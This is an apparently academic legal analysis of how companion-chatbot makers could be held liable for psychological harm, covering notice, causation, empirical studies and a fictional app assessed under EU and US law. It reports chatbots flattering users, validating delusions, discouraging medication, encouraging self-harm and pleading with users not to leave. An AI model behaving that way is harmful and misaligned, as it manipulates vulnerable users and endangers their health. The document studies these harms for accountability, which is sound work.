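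In March 2023, Belgian newspapers reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversations with a character on the companion app Chai. No court established that the chatbot caused his death, but a report can put a company on notice of a risk without proving causation. These reports would also have alerted other makers of companion apps.

Staff warnings are most useful as evidence when they reached someone who could act on them. Sometimes the knowledge is split between employees, as when an engineer knows that the model is optimised for long conversations and a safety analyst knows that the longest ones often involve people in crisis. US courts disagree about whether they can combine what different employees knew to establish corporate knowledge. This matters less in a negligence case, because the claimant can argue that a reasonable company would have made sure the two employees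 talked to each other.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the one that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly "off", but OpenAI released it anyway because its other tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. Its launch process had no specific test for sycophancy.

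Williams and colleagues had published their warning about this kind of feedback five months earlier. Someone harmed during those few days in April could cite the paper as well as the testers' doubts, although "slightly off" is a vague warning. The case is much stronger for injuries after 2 May 2025, when OpenAI published the fuller explanation. Other companies that trained on users' ratings could also have learned from it.

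A claimant in a US federal court generally cannot use the withdrawal to prove that OpenAI was at fault for earlier injuries. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence excludes evidence of later safety measures for that purpose, so that companies are not afraid to fix their products. The claimant may still be able to use the withdrawal to show that a safer version was feasible, if OpenAI disputes this.

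Published research can show what an expert would have known. *Position* (2026) calls sycophancy "a predictable failure mode" and argues that OpenAI's experience was not a rare exception. The paper appeared in August 2026, so it does little to show what an expert would have known at the time of an injury in 2024. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) is relevant to companies that rely on disclaimers. In its mathematical model, perfectly rational users who know that a chatbot may flatter them can still become convinced of something false. A moderately sycophantic chatbot can be more dangerous than an extremely sycophantic one because its flattery is harder to detect. The model does not show how often this happens to real people, but it gives companies a reason to test whether their warnings work.

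Notice of a risk does not by itself make a company liable, because the company may have investigated the warning and found good reason to think its product was safe. But ignoring a warning is hard to defend. Knox and colleagues report that several US courts have been open to failure-to-warn claims where companies demonstrably knew of a danger and did nothing.

### The incentive not to look

Companies may object that a law based on knowledge punishes those that study their products. The calculation above was possible only because OpenAI published its figures. A claimant would have no such figures to cite against a competitor that never counted its suicidal users, and that competitor's lawyers might advise it not to start counting.

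The objection is strongest against rules that require actual knowledge. US courts limit the advantage of ignorance through the doctrine of wilful blindness. If a company believes that a danger very probably exists and deliberately avoids confirming it, a court may treat the company as having known. A company that cancels a study because the first results looked bad would run this risk, but the doctrine would probably not apply to one that never thought of doing a study.

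Negligence law gives companies less reason to avoid testing because it holds them responsible for dangers they should have discovered. Ayres and Balkin would include thorough testing in the duty of care. In practice, a company without test results still has an advantage, because the claimant must pay experts to reconstruct what the company could have measured cheaply.

Legislators could remove most of this advantage by making tests compulsory. The risk assessments in the proposed EU KIDS Act are a step in this direction. Such tests are feasible. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends tests published with Google's Gemini 3 Pro model, measured both how often a model used manipulative techniques and whether they changed what people believed and did. The experiments, run in three countries, covered public policy, finance and health rather than companionship,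 but a companion app company could adapt the method to moments when users say goodbye or cancel.

Some companies would prefer a legal privilege that keeps their internal safety studies out of court. This might encourage more research, but it would also hide the best evidence from the families who need it. A better compromise would be to let a company use its tests as evidence of reasonable care if it acted promptly on the results. A company that found and fixed a problem would be in a stronger position than one that never tested for it, and a company that ignored a problem it had found would be in the weakest position.

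## Proving that a chatbot caused psychological harm

A company that ignored clear warnings can still win if the claimant cannot show that its chatbot made anyone ill. Suppose Nora, who is 17, has had mild anxiety since childhood. When she says goodnight, her companion app often answers with a plea to stay. Over one winter she sleeps less and less, stops seeing her friends and develops severe depression.

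Nora's family has to prove that the pleas designed into the chatbot kept her awake and away from her friends, and that losing sleep and company made her depressed. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the other. The farewell study tested only whether pleas keep people in a chat, and a psychiatrist can explain how lost sleep contributes to depression without knowing why Nora was awake.

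Under the AI Act, an EU authority needs only a plausible causal link, and a court applying the EU's new liability rules can sometimes presume causation. In a US court, Nora's family must show that each causal link is more likely than not.

### But-for causation and substantial factors

US courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the product's defect or the defendant's carelessness. The answer depends on what the court imagines in place of that defect or carelessness. Knox and colleagues measure harm against two alternatives, a world without the companion chatbot and a world with a more responsibly designed one.

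If Nora's family complains about the pleas, the court should imagine the same app saying goodnight politely. If she would have stayed up anyway because she loved the conversations, the app may have caused her illness but the pleas did not, and the claim about them fails. For a claim about a missing warning, the court can instead imagine that her parents had been warned, in which case they might have removed the app.

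The but-for test gives an odd result when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If Nora used two companion apps, and either alone would have kept her awake enough to make her ill, each company could argue that she would have become ill even without its product. Courts make an exception for such cases. California courts ask jurors whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor", meaning that it contributed to the harm and was more than remote or trivial, even if it wasn't the only cause. But jurors are normally also told that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so plaintiffs must usually still meet the but-for test.

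### Taking the victim as found

The company will point to Nora's childhood anxiety. Under a long-standing rule, a defendant is liable for the full harm it causes, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. If the pleas would have given most teenagers a few bad weeks but gave Nora severe depression, the company is liable for the depression.

This rule concerns how much harm the company must pay for, not whether the app caused any. The company pays only for the harm it added, so if Nora already had moderate depression, the jury should compensate her only for the worsening. When jurors cannot separate the old illness from the new harm, some states make the company pay for both.

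The rule is weaker for purely emotional harm. Many courts ask whether a person of ordinary sensitivity would have suffered, unless the defendant knew that the plaintiff was unusually sensitive. Nora's stored conversations could help show that the company knew she was.

### When suicide or violence breaks the link

US courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, a free act that breaks the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the death. Some still start from that position. In *Turcios v. DeBruler* (2015), a landlord began demolishing a building while a family was living in it, and the husband killed himself. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected the claims over his death because the family had not alleged facts showing that suicide was a likely result of the landlord's conduct.

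Courts have made several exceptions. One applies when the defendant caused a mental illness that left the person unable to understand the act or resist the impulse. Proving this requires evidence of the person's state of mind in their last hours, which is often scarce. Another applies when the defendant meant to cause serious distress. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court allowed such a claim even if the man who died knew what he was doing. Few chatbot companies will have intended to cause such distress. Hospitals and jails, which have a duty to prevent suicide, can also be liable.

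Missouri's highest court went further in *Kivland v. Columbia Orthopaedic Group* (2011), in which a man killed himself after surgery left him in severe pain. The court let his family go to trial without proving that he was insane, as long as an expert could show that the suicide was a natural and probable consequence of the injury.

The exception that best fits companion chatbots depends on why the defendant's conduct was careless. A company that offers a confidant to lonely people and has no procedure for suicidal users is careless because one of them might die, so a court should not treat the suicide as an unexpected event. The argument is weaker if the family complains only about manipulative subscription offers, because the obvious risk of those is lost money.

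Violence against someone else raises the same question, but the user's crime comes between the chatbot and the harm. The federal appeals court that rejected the 2002 claim over video games and films found the killing unforeseeable and treated it as a superseding cause. The killer was one of a vast number of people who had seen the same material. The estate of Suzanne Adams, by contrast, alleges that a chatbot told her son that she was plotting against him. If so, it helped make her the target. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court held a radio station liable after a contest led teenagers to race across Los Angeles and force a motorist off the road. A chatbot company could still distinguish a murder, because those teenagers were reckless but did not set out to kill anyone.

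The company might also argue that the chatbot caused the harm autonomously. A California statute has barred AI developers from using this defense since January 2026, but they can still dispute causation in other ways.

### What the trials can show

Nora's lawyers may first have to prove that a companion chatbot can cause depression at all (general causation). The jury would then consider her own history and whether the chatbot caused her depression (specific causation). Randomised trials are the best evidence of general causation because they assign participants to products by chance.

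*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports the best-known trial, by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions significantly affected loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures.

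A company can cite this trial against a claim that an engaging voice makes ordinary users lonely within a month, but not as proof that chatbots are harmless, because everyone in the trial used one. Claimants will prefer the result for heavy users, but participants were not randomly assigned to heavy use. An earlier version of the paper reported some differences between the conditions, so it matters which version an expert relies on.

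In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, a month later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. This helps a company answer the claim that companion apps are inherently addictive. But the researchers paid participants and told them how long to chat, conditions very different from those of a lonely teenager who chooses to spend five hours a night with an app.

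The trial most useful to claimants changed the design itself. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal workings of an open model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. They assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the colder versions, the relationship-seeking ones had these effects:

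| Outcome | Effect of the relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | 6 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | 6 points higher |
| Helpfulness (0–100) | No significant difference |
| Emotional health, combining depression, anxiety and well-being | No difference (95% confidence interval: −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations) |
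| Social health, combining loneliness and social connection | No significant difference |

This is strong evidence that design can cause attachment. It also helps a claimant who needs to show that a safer alternative design existed, because the colder versions were about as helpful and people liked them more as the weeks passed. It does not show that attachment leads to illness, and the company's lawyers will cite the last two rows in its defence.

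They would be right about the average user, but an average can hide severe harm to a few people. If one person in 200 had deteriorated by two full standard deviations, the average would have moved by only 0.01 standard deviations, far too little for this trial to detect. Kirk and colleagues warn that they studied the general population and that vulnerable users may fare worse. Researchers cannot ethically assign suicidal teenagers to a manipulative chatbot, so courts will probably never have an experiment that settles the question.

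### Evidence that companions relieve loneliness

Companies can also cite studies that found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) compared a session with a companion to doing nothing, watching videos and talking to a person, and followed another group for a week. It found that companions reduced loneliness. In a survey of older people in Guangzhou, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that those who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human connections, but that users who depended on it more were lonelier. Participants answered only once, so the survey cannot establish cause and effect.

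The choice of comparison also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a 2026 experiment that assigned students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to a randomly chosen student, or write in a journal. Talking to another student reduced loneliness most, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

These studies make it hard to argue in court that companion chatbots harm everyone, and they are evidence of benefits when a court weighs a design's risks and benefits. But they do little to rebut Nora's claim, because an app can comfort people and still make some of them ill by begging them at two in the morning not to leave.

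### Longer studies and reverse causation

Studies that follow users for a year better show how dependence develops, but researchers don't assign people to use an app for that long. This leaves room for reverse causation. Lonely and distressed people may seek out chatbots, so heavy users would be unhappier than others even if the chatbot had no effect on them. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), for example, found that heavier users had smaller social networks. They might have neglected their friends because of the chatbot, or had few friends before they started using it.

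Surveying the same people several times lets researchers check which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more emotional isolation. People who felt less connected also turned to chatbots more later on. With a broader measure of social connection, only the second effect remained. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

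Both sides can use this study. The company will say that Nora was lonely before she used the app, and her lawyers will say that loneliness led her to an app that made her lonelier. Both accounts can be true, and if they are, Nora benefits from the rule that a defendant must take its victim as it finds her.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Intensity of chatbot use at the start had no significant direct link to later well-being. But intensive users tended to remain so, and people who used chatbots intensively at the second survey saw less of other people and had lower well-being. These indirect links with initial use were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

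This fits the theory that chatbots displace human company, which is one way Nora's behaviour could have led to her illness. However, Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so unhappiness may have led people to spend less time with others. Nearly two thirds of the original users did not take part in the follow-up, and those who became very ill may be among them. The researchers also did not measure the effect of any particular design. An expert could present the study as consistent with Nora's case, but it would not be enough to prove the case on its own.

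Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that the same Stanford laboratory also found lower well-being among users with few social ties who sought emotional support from companion chatbots. Many claimants resemble these users, but reverse causation is also most likely in this group.

### Clinical reports of delusions

Psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots. The review *The Parallel Consultation* notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that these reports cannot prove that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The reports are still useful to lawyers because they show what competing explanations look like in a real patient.

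Shah and Morrin had a transcript of their patient's conversation with ChatGPT (*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, 2026). *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a girl whose parents found thousands of messages on her phone. The patient in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) was already receiving treatment when his chatbot use grew.

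| Patient | Contact with the chatbot | Other possible causes | Claim the facts best support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in his 30s (Shah and Morrin) | It praised his "spiritual awakening", played down mania and discouraged his antipsychotic medicine | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, all taken before the conversation began | The chatbot delayed treatment |
| Girl of 13 (Aquilina) | Over three months, it told her that a romantic interest liked her back and suggested she had supernatural powers | Family history, earlier depression and anxiety, bullying, a probable virus, energy drinks | The chatbot contributed to the episode, partly by keeping her awake |
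| Man of 19 (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas) | He came to spend most evenings with it after his diagnosis | An existing psychosis | The chatbot hindered his recovery |

Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of their patient's psychosis, so a claim that ChatGPT made him psychotic would probably fail. But he refused his medicine in the emergency department and gave the chatbot's advice as a reason, which is unusually direct evidence that it affected his behaviour. The compensation might be small, because he accepted the medicine once he was admitted.

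For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at one US medical centre and identified 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. The chatbot seemed to amplify existing or emerging symptoms in 18 of these patients, and to set off symptoms in only three who had previously been healthy.

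The true number is probably higher, since the count includes patients only if a clinician recorded their chatbot use. Of the 28 cases, 24 dated from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. More people were using chatbots by then and more doctors were asking about them, so a claimant would have difficulty using the timing to blame that model's sycophancy. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation, but their results suggest that claims about a worsened illness will usually be easier to support than claims about a new one. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, so in those cases the company may not be able to point to a long history of psychosis.

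### Logs of harmful conversations and a simulated user

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them recruited through a support group. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to suggest that it was sentient. Of its responses to 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, 56% discouraged self-harm or pointed to help, and about 10% encouraged or enabled self-harm.

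These figures can help to prove that a chatbot reinforced its users' beliefs and that a company with access to similar logs could have noticed, but they cannot prove general causation. All 19 people had been harmed, and without comparable users who stayed well, nobody can tell whether the same replies are just as common in harmless conversations. A lawyer should also be careful with the result for violent thoughts, because the paper gives the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged them as a third in one place and 17% in another.

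*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* simulates conversations with both impartial and sycophantic chatbots, which provides the comparison group that the logs lack. The simulated user starts undecided between a true and a false claim and updates her belief by the rules of probability over 100 rounds of conversation. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often she became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it happened in half of the conversations when all replies were sycophantic.

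Only the sycophancy changed, so within the model it caused the false beliefs. The effect was smaller but remained when the chatbot could state only true facts and chose the ones the user wanted to hear. A company therefore cannot assume it is safe just because its chatbot told a claimant only accurate things. But no human took part, and becoming sure of a false claim is not a mental illness. If other evidence suggests that harm occurred, an expert can use the model to explain how it might have come about.

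### From relative risk to one person's case

Suppose a future study finds that heavy users of a companion app develop depression more often than similar people who do not use it. The relative risk (RR) is the risk among heavy users divided by the risk among non-users. If the app caused the whole difference, the share of heavy users' cases that would not have occurred without it is 1 − 1/RR. Lawyers call this share the probability of causation.

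| Relative risk | Cases per 1,000 non-users | Cases per 1,000 heavy users | Extra cases | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 10/30 = 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20/40 = 50% |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 40/60 = 67% |

A civil claimant must show that causation is more likely than not, so some courts have required a relative risk above 2. A federal appeals court took this approach in 1995, in a case about birth defects and the morning sickness drug Bendectin. Other courts accept a lower figure if evidence about the individual claimant raises the probability of causation above 50%.

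None of the studies above gives a relative risk for a diagnosed illness. The nearest figure comes from Kirk and colleagues, who looked for people wanting the AI more while liking it less, a possible sign of dependence. Their results imply that this pattern was about 1.5 times as common among people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking version as among those who discussed politics with a colder one. By the formula, the design and the topic together would account for about a third of such cases.

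The formula can mislead badly when a court applies it to one person. Take the first row of the table, and suppose that 100 of the 1,000 heavy users are socially isolated:

| Group | Cases without the app | Cases with the app | Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 isolated users | 5 | 15 | 3 | 67% |
| 900 other users | 15 | 15 | 1 | 0% |
| All 1,000 | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 33% |

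The 33% figure holds for the group as a whole but does not apply to any individual in it. On these numbers, an isolated user should win and anyone else should lose, but a court that looked only at the bottom row would reject both claims.

The formula also counts only extra cases. If Nora would have become depressed at 30 anyway and the app brought the illness forward to 17, she has lost 13 healthy years, but a study that followed people until 40 would not count her as an extra case. And if distressed people seek out the app, the relative risk is too high, and so is any probability calculated from it.

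### What a full chat log adds

Social media claimants could show how long they had spent on an app and what it had recommended, but there was usually no record of what they thought about it. Kumar and colleagues ask how anyone could prove that a chatbot's replies led a person to do something harmful. The best answer so far is a complete chat log, because it records every message from both sides and when it was sent.

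Nora's log could help with each link. If she types "goodnight" at 11 p.m. on 60 evenings, receives a plea on 40 of them and stays an hour longer on those nights than on the other 20, the pleas probably kept her awake. The comparison is stronger if the app varied its goodbyes at random, as a company might do in an experiment on user retention. The log may also show when she first mentioned feeling hopeless. If she did so two weeks before installing the app's romantic character, that timing weakens any claim that the character harmed her.

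Breaks from the chatbot can also provide evidence of causation. Doctors who suspect that a drug is causing a symptom may stop the drug, see whether the symptom fades, and note whether it returns when the patient resumes the drug. If Nora's sleep and mood improved during a two-week holiday without her phone and worsened when she got it back, that pattern supports her claim, although the holiday itself may also have helped.

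A log can also help with the but-for question. An expert could feed Nora's messages to a version of the chatbot without the alleged defect and compare the replies. The patient in Shah and Morrin tried something similar after he recovered. He gave another model the same prompt, and it suggested that he see a doctor. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues for testing chatbots on long, realistic conversations with vulnerable people, which would make such comparisons more systematic. But a real user would have answered the safer replies differently, so after a few messages the replay no longer resembles any conversation that could have taken place.

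The log does not record Nora's life away from the app, so it may omit the bullying at school and her parents' divorce. She may also have been talking to a different chatbot. Shah and Morrin could not rule out that their patient had told ChatGPT in a separate chat to be so supportive. People also exaggerate and play roles, so a message about wanting to die may be sincere, or it may be a line in a story that Nora and the character were writing. Even a reply that urges suicide minutes before a death does not by itself show that the person would otherwise have lived, though few jurors will need much more evidence to reach that conclusion.

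The company will use the log as well. The log may contain a hundred referrals to a helpline, or a message in which Nora says the companion is the only thing keeping her going.

### How courts screen the experts

Jurors cannot judge most of this evidence without help, so both sides call experts, and the judge decides which of them the jury may hear. In federal courts, Rule 702 requires the side calling an expert to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Under *Daubert* (1993), judges consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its error rate is, what standards control its use, and whether other experts accept it. Some states, including New York and Illinois, focus on whether experts in the field generally accept the method. California, where most of the OpenAI cases are pending, applies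 that test to new scientific techniques and also lets judges exclude speculative opinions.

Excluding an expert's testimony can end a whole litigation. In 2017, a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert who linked the antidepressant Zoloft to birth defects, and the resulting dismissal of more than 300 claims.

The Supreme Court held in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. An expert who concluded from the 19 chat logs alone that chatbots cause psychosis would risk exclusion under this rule. So should a company's expert who argues that five hours a night is safe because ten minutes a day did no harm in a three-week trial.

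To assess specific causation, experts commonly list the plausible causes of an illness and rule out as many as they can. This is hard in a case like that of Aquilina's patient, where at least half a dozen possible causes may all have contributed. An expert does not have to rule out every other cause, but must explain why the chatbot still made a difference. After a suicide, the expert must reconstruct the person's state of mind from records and interviews. Courts have sometimes distrusted this method, but a complete chat log gives it a much firmer basis.

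Experts will probably use language models to read logs that are too long for a person, and opposing lawyers will ask about the error rate. In the study of delusional spirals, the model flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but the researchers confirmed only 82 when they checked by hand. An expert who skipped that check would have wrongly told the jury that the other 51 messages expressed violent thoughts.

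## One companion app assessed under each law

The following company, its app and its three users are fictional. A Californian company launches a companion app for adults in January 2027 and checks users' ages only by asking for a date of birth. It has 900 employees and earns €200 million a year worldwide, €40 million of it in the EU. The app's characters remember what users confide and plead with them when they say goodbye.

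Soon after launch, the company tests the pleas on randomly chosen subscribers. Renewals rise from 50 in every 100 subscribers without the pleas to 56 with them, an increase of 12%. Nobody checks whether the pleas affect sleep, mood or other spending, and the company extends them to all subscribers.

- **Tom**, 34, is healthy but has no friends in the city he has moved to. Over ten months he spends €200 on his subscription and €8,800, nearly all his savings, on virtual gifts for his character. Whenever he talks about cancelling, it asks how he can abandon it the way everyone abandoned him.
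- **Lea**, 15, enters a false date of birth and uses the free version. She tells her character about her class and about a school trip that her friends left her out of. When she says goodnight, it asks, "Are you leaving me out too?" She sleeps less and less, develops depression and harms herself.
- **Irene**, 41, tells her character on the first day that she has bipolar disorder. Months later she starts to believe that radio presenters are sending her messages, and the character agrees. She asks whether her tablets are blocking the messages, and it says they might be. She stops taking them the next morning. Two weeks later she is in hospital with manic psychosis.

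To compare the laws, suppose each of them lives first in Germany, which has adopted the new product liability rules, and then in California.

### How each claim would probably end

| Law | Tom | Lea | Irene |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 5** | Doubtful: did the pleas impair his ability to decide and cause the large losses? | Likely met: the app used a weakness due to her age | Doubtful: did the app use her illness, or just agree with her? |
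| **EU consumer law** | Likely met: the pleas affect renewals | Doubtful: is staying on a free app a transactional decision? | Not met: stopping medicine is not a decision about the app |
| **EU product liability** | Not met: he lost only money | Likely met, if the court presumes the causal link | Likely met: the chat log connects the app to her relapse |
| **FTC unfairness test** | Doubtful: could he reasonably have avoided the loss? | Likely met: a child could not reasonably avoid this injury | Doubtful: is there a pattern or just one bad conversation? |
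| **US negligence** | Not met: he lost only money | Doubtful: would she have stayed well without the pleas? | Likely met: the harm was foreseeable and the log shows how it happened |

A court could disagree with any of these predictions. In California, the company would also raise the free speech defence, and no appeals court has settled whether that defence applies to chatbots.

**Tom**'s strongest case is under consumer law. An authority only has to show a likely effect on people's decisions, and the company has measured one. The company's location is no defence because the directive covers foreign traders that target EU consumers, as the Commission's memorandum on the Digital Fairness Act confirms.

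The AI Act is harder to apply to Tom's case. Loneliness falls outside Article 5(1)(b), so the authority must rely on Article 5(1)(a) and connect the pleas to significant harm. Losing €9,000 is significant for Tom, but the company tested only renewals, which account for €200 of that loss. The authority would need to find out whether users also buy more gifts after a plea, which the company's payment records could show.

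The 12% figure also does little to help Tom recover his own money. Only six of the 56 renewals (about 11%) happened because of the pleas, so the test alone does not show that his were among them. His chat log might show that they were. If he said three times that he was cancelling and changed his mind within minutes of each plea, a court could reasonably conclude that the pleas worked on him.

Negligence law generally does not compensate purely financial losses, so Tom would have to rely on consumer law in California too. Under the FTC's test, the company would argue that a healthy adult could have stopped buying gifts. The FTC would reply that Tom had become dependent on the character by then, and it would need evidence of such dependence from other users as well.

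Lea's case under the AI Act is strong even though the company says the app is for adults. The authority does not have to prove that anyone knew her age, and she had talked about her class for months to a system that stored what she said. Article 5(1)(b) is a better fit than Article 5(1)(a) because the plea used a teenager's fear of exclusion. A generic "please don't go" would point towards Article 5(1)(a).

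How consumer law would apply is less certain because she never paid. Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, staying on the app would clearly count as a transactional decision. The proposed KIDS Act would be an even simpler route, since the company never established that she was an adult. A bot that acts upset when a child leaves is one of Roeingh's examples of how regular use can turn into reliance.

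Her claim for compensation is stronger in Germany than in California, mainly because a German court may presume the causal link. In California, her family has the burden of proof throughout, and the company will say that the other girls' behaviour made her ill. Either court might reduce her compensation because she lied about her age, although the lie was foreseeable.

**Irene** has the best evidence of causation. Her log contains the question about the tablets and the character's answer, and she stopped taking them the next morning. Her earlier illness does not defeat the claim, because she is seeking compensation for the relapse, not the disorder. The company's best argument is that people entering a manic episode often stop their medicine without encouragement. Her psychiatrist would have to explain why that is unlikely here, for example because she had taken it reliably for six years,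 including during an earlier episode.

Under the AI Act, her bipolar disorder probably counts as a disability, but the authority must also show that the app made use of it. The company might demonstrate that the model agrees with almost everyone about almost everything, which would support the argument that the app did not exploit her illness. The authority could answer that Article 5(1)(a) also covers unintended effects, as in the Commission's example of the well-being chatbot.

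Consumer law does not fit what happened to Irene, because the character wasn't influencing a decision about its own product. If it had told her that the premium plan would make the radio messages clearer, the result would probably be different.

### The largest possible fines

| Rule | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Article 5** | 7% of €200 million is €14 million, so the higher fixed amount applies | €35 million |
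| **Digital Fairness Act proposal, fine by the Commission** | 6% of €200 million | €12 million |
| **Digital Fairness Act proposal, coordinated national cases** | 4% of €40 million, if every EU country is concerned | At least €1.6 million; national law may set a higher maximum |

The AI Act maximum would be only €14 million if the company counted as small or medium-sized. Under the EU's usual definition, a company with a turnover of €200 million can still qualify if it has fewer than 250 staff and a balance sheet total of no more than €43 million. A software company with few assets might meet that test. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) reports that the July amendment to the AI Act extended several concessions to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and a turnover below €150 million. The fictional company exceeds both limits.

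The Commission could impose the €12 million fine only for a widespread infringement with a "Union dimension", as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains. Sending the same kind of plea to users across the EU would probably qualify. If turnover figures were unavailable in a national case, for example because the company hid its accounts, the maximum fine would still be at least €2 million. A parallel proposal would require companies based outside the EU to appoint a legal representative within it to cooperate with authorities, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026).

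If all the company's EU revenue came from renewals, the pleas would bring in 40 − 40/1.12, or about €4.3 million a year. The actual figure is lower because some revenue comes from gifts and first payments. A fine of €1.6 million could therefore be less than the company would lose by dropping the pleas for a year, while a fine of €12 million would equal almost three years of the extra income.

Authorities could also punish the same pleas under both laws. In its guidelines, the European Commission says that a practice banned by Article 5 may also infringe other EU law, and that authorities can then enforce both. The Court of Justice accepted in *bpost* (2022) that two authorities may pursue the same conduct under different rules, provided that they coordinate and the total penalty is proportionate. The company would therefore probably not have to pay €47 million, but it could still be fined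 under both laws.

### Changing one fact at a time

| User | No internal test | A tested safeguard | An earlier complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tom** | AI Act: doubtful → not met | No change | No change |
| **Lea** | No change | AI Act and FTC: likely → doubtful | No change |
| **Irene** | No change | AI Act: doubtful → not met; negligence: likely → doubtful | AI Act: doubtful → likely |

Suppose the company had added the pleas without measuring their effect on renewals. An authority applying the AI Act to Tom's case would lack its best evidence that the company wanted to change people's decisions. It could still try to prove that the pleas changed decisions, but the published farewell experiments measured time spent chatting and messages sent, not purchases. The consumer law case would still hold, because a plea to someone who is cancelling is likely to influence him even if the company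 never tested it, though the authority would have to do more work to show this.

The missing test would make little difference to Lea and Irene because it concerned renewals, not depression or delusions. Their lawyers could argue that a careful company would have tested for both.

Running the test and then deleting the results would be much worse for the company than never running it. A German court could presume that the app was defective if the company failed to disclose evidence as ordered. A US court could let jurors assume that records the company destroyed on purpose were unfavourable to it.

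Now suppose the company had built a filter that looks for signs that a user is a child, suicidal or delusional. When the filter finds them, it switches off the pleas, stops the character from agreeing with delusions and offers help. It caught 95% of cases in realistic tests, and the company kept checking it after launch, but the filter missed Lea and Irene.

Under the AI Act, the company could now argue that it had foreseen the harm and taken appropriate measures. In Irene's case, it could add that any remaining manipulation was incidental. Her negligence claim would also become doubtful, because a jury might find that the filter amounted to reasonable care. The FTC would have a weaker case about minors if few of them still received pleas.

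The product liability claims would still be likely to succeed, because they do not depend on fault. The company would argue that the public cannot expect a filter to catch everyone. That argument is reasonable when a user has hidden her illness, but Irene named her diagnosis on the first day. The filter would not change Tom's case, since it does not screen for loneliness or unusual spending.

**An earlier complaint.** Finally, suppose there was no filter, and that six months before Irene's relapse another user's sister had written to the company. She said a character had encouraged her brother to stop taking his antipsychotic medicine. Customer support thanked her for the feedback and closed the ticket.

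The company could then hardly call the behaviour incidental or unforeseeable, so Irene's case under the AI Act would probably succeed. Her negligence claim was already strong, and in California she might also win punitive damages if someone with the power to act had read the complaint and knowingly ignored the danger. One complaint does not establish a pattern for the FTC, but investigators could use it to decide what to search for in the company's other conversations.

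This complaint would not help Lea much, because it concerned a different danger. A complaint from her own mother that gave Lea's age would help much more. The company would then have known that she was a minor, and if it had left her account open, California's extra duties towards minors would have applied.

### What the company should have tested, changed and recorded

| Problem | Test | Change | Record |
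|---|---|---|---|
| **Pleas** | Send goodbyes from many simulated users and count the replies that apply pressure | Polite goodbyes for everyone | Results, and who decided what to do about them |
| **Memory** | Run the same script with and without a painful disclosure | No use of painful disclosures in goodbyes or offers | Character instructions and memory settings for each version |
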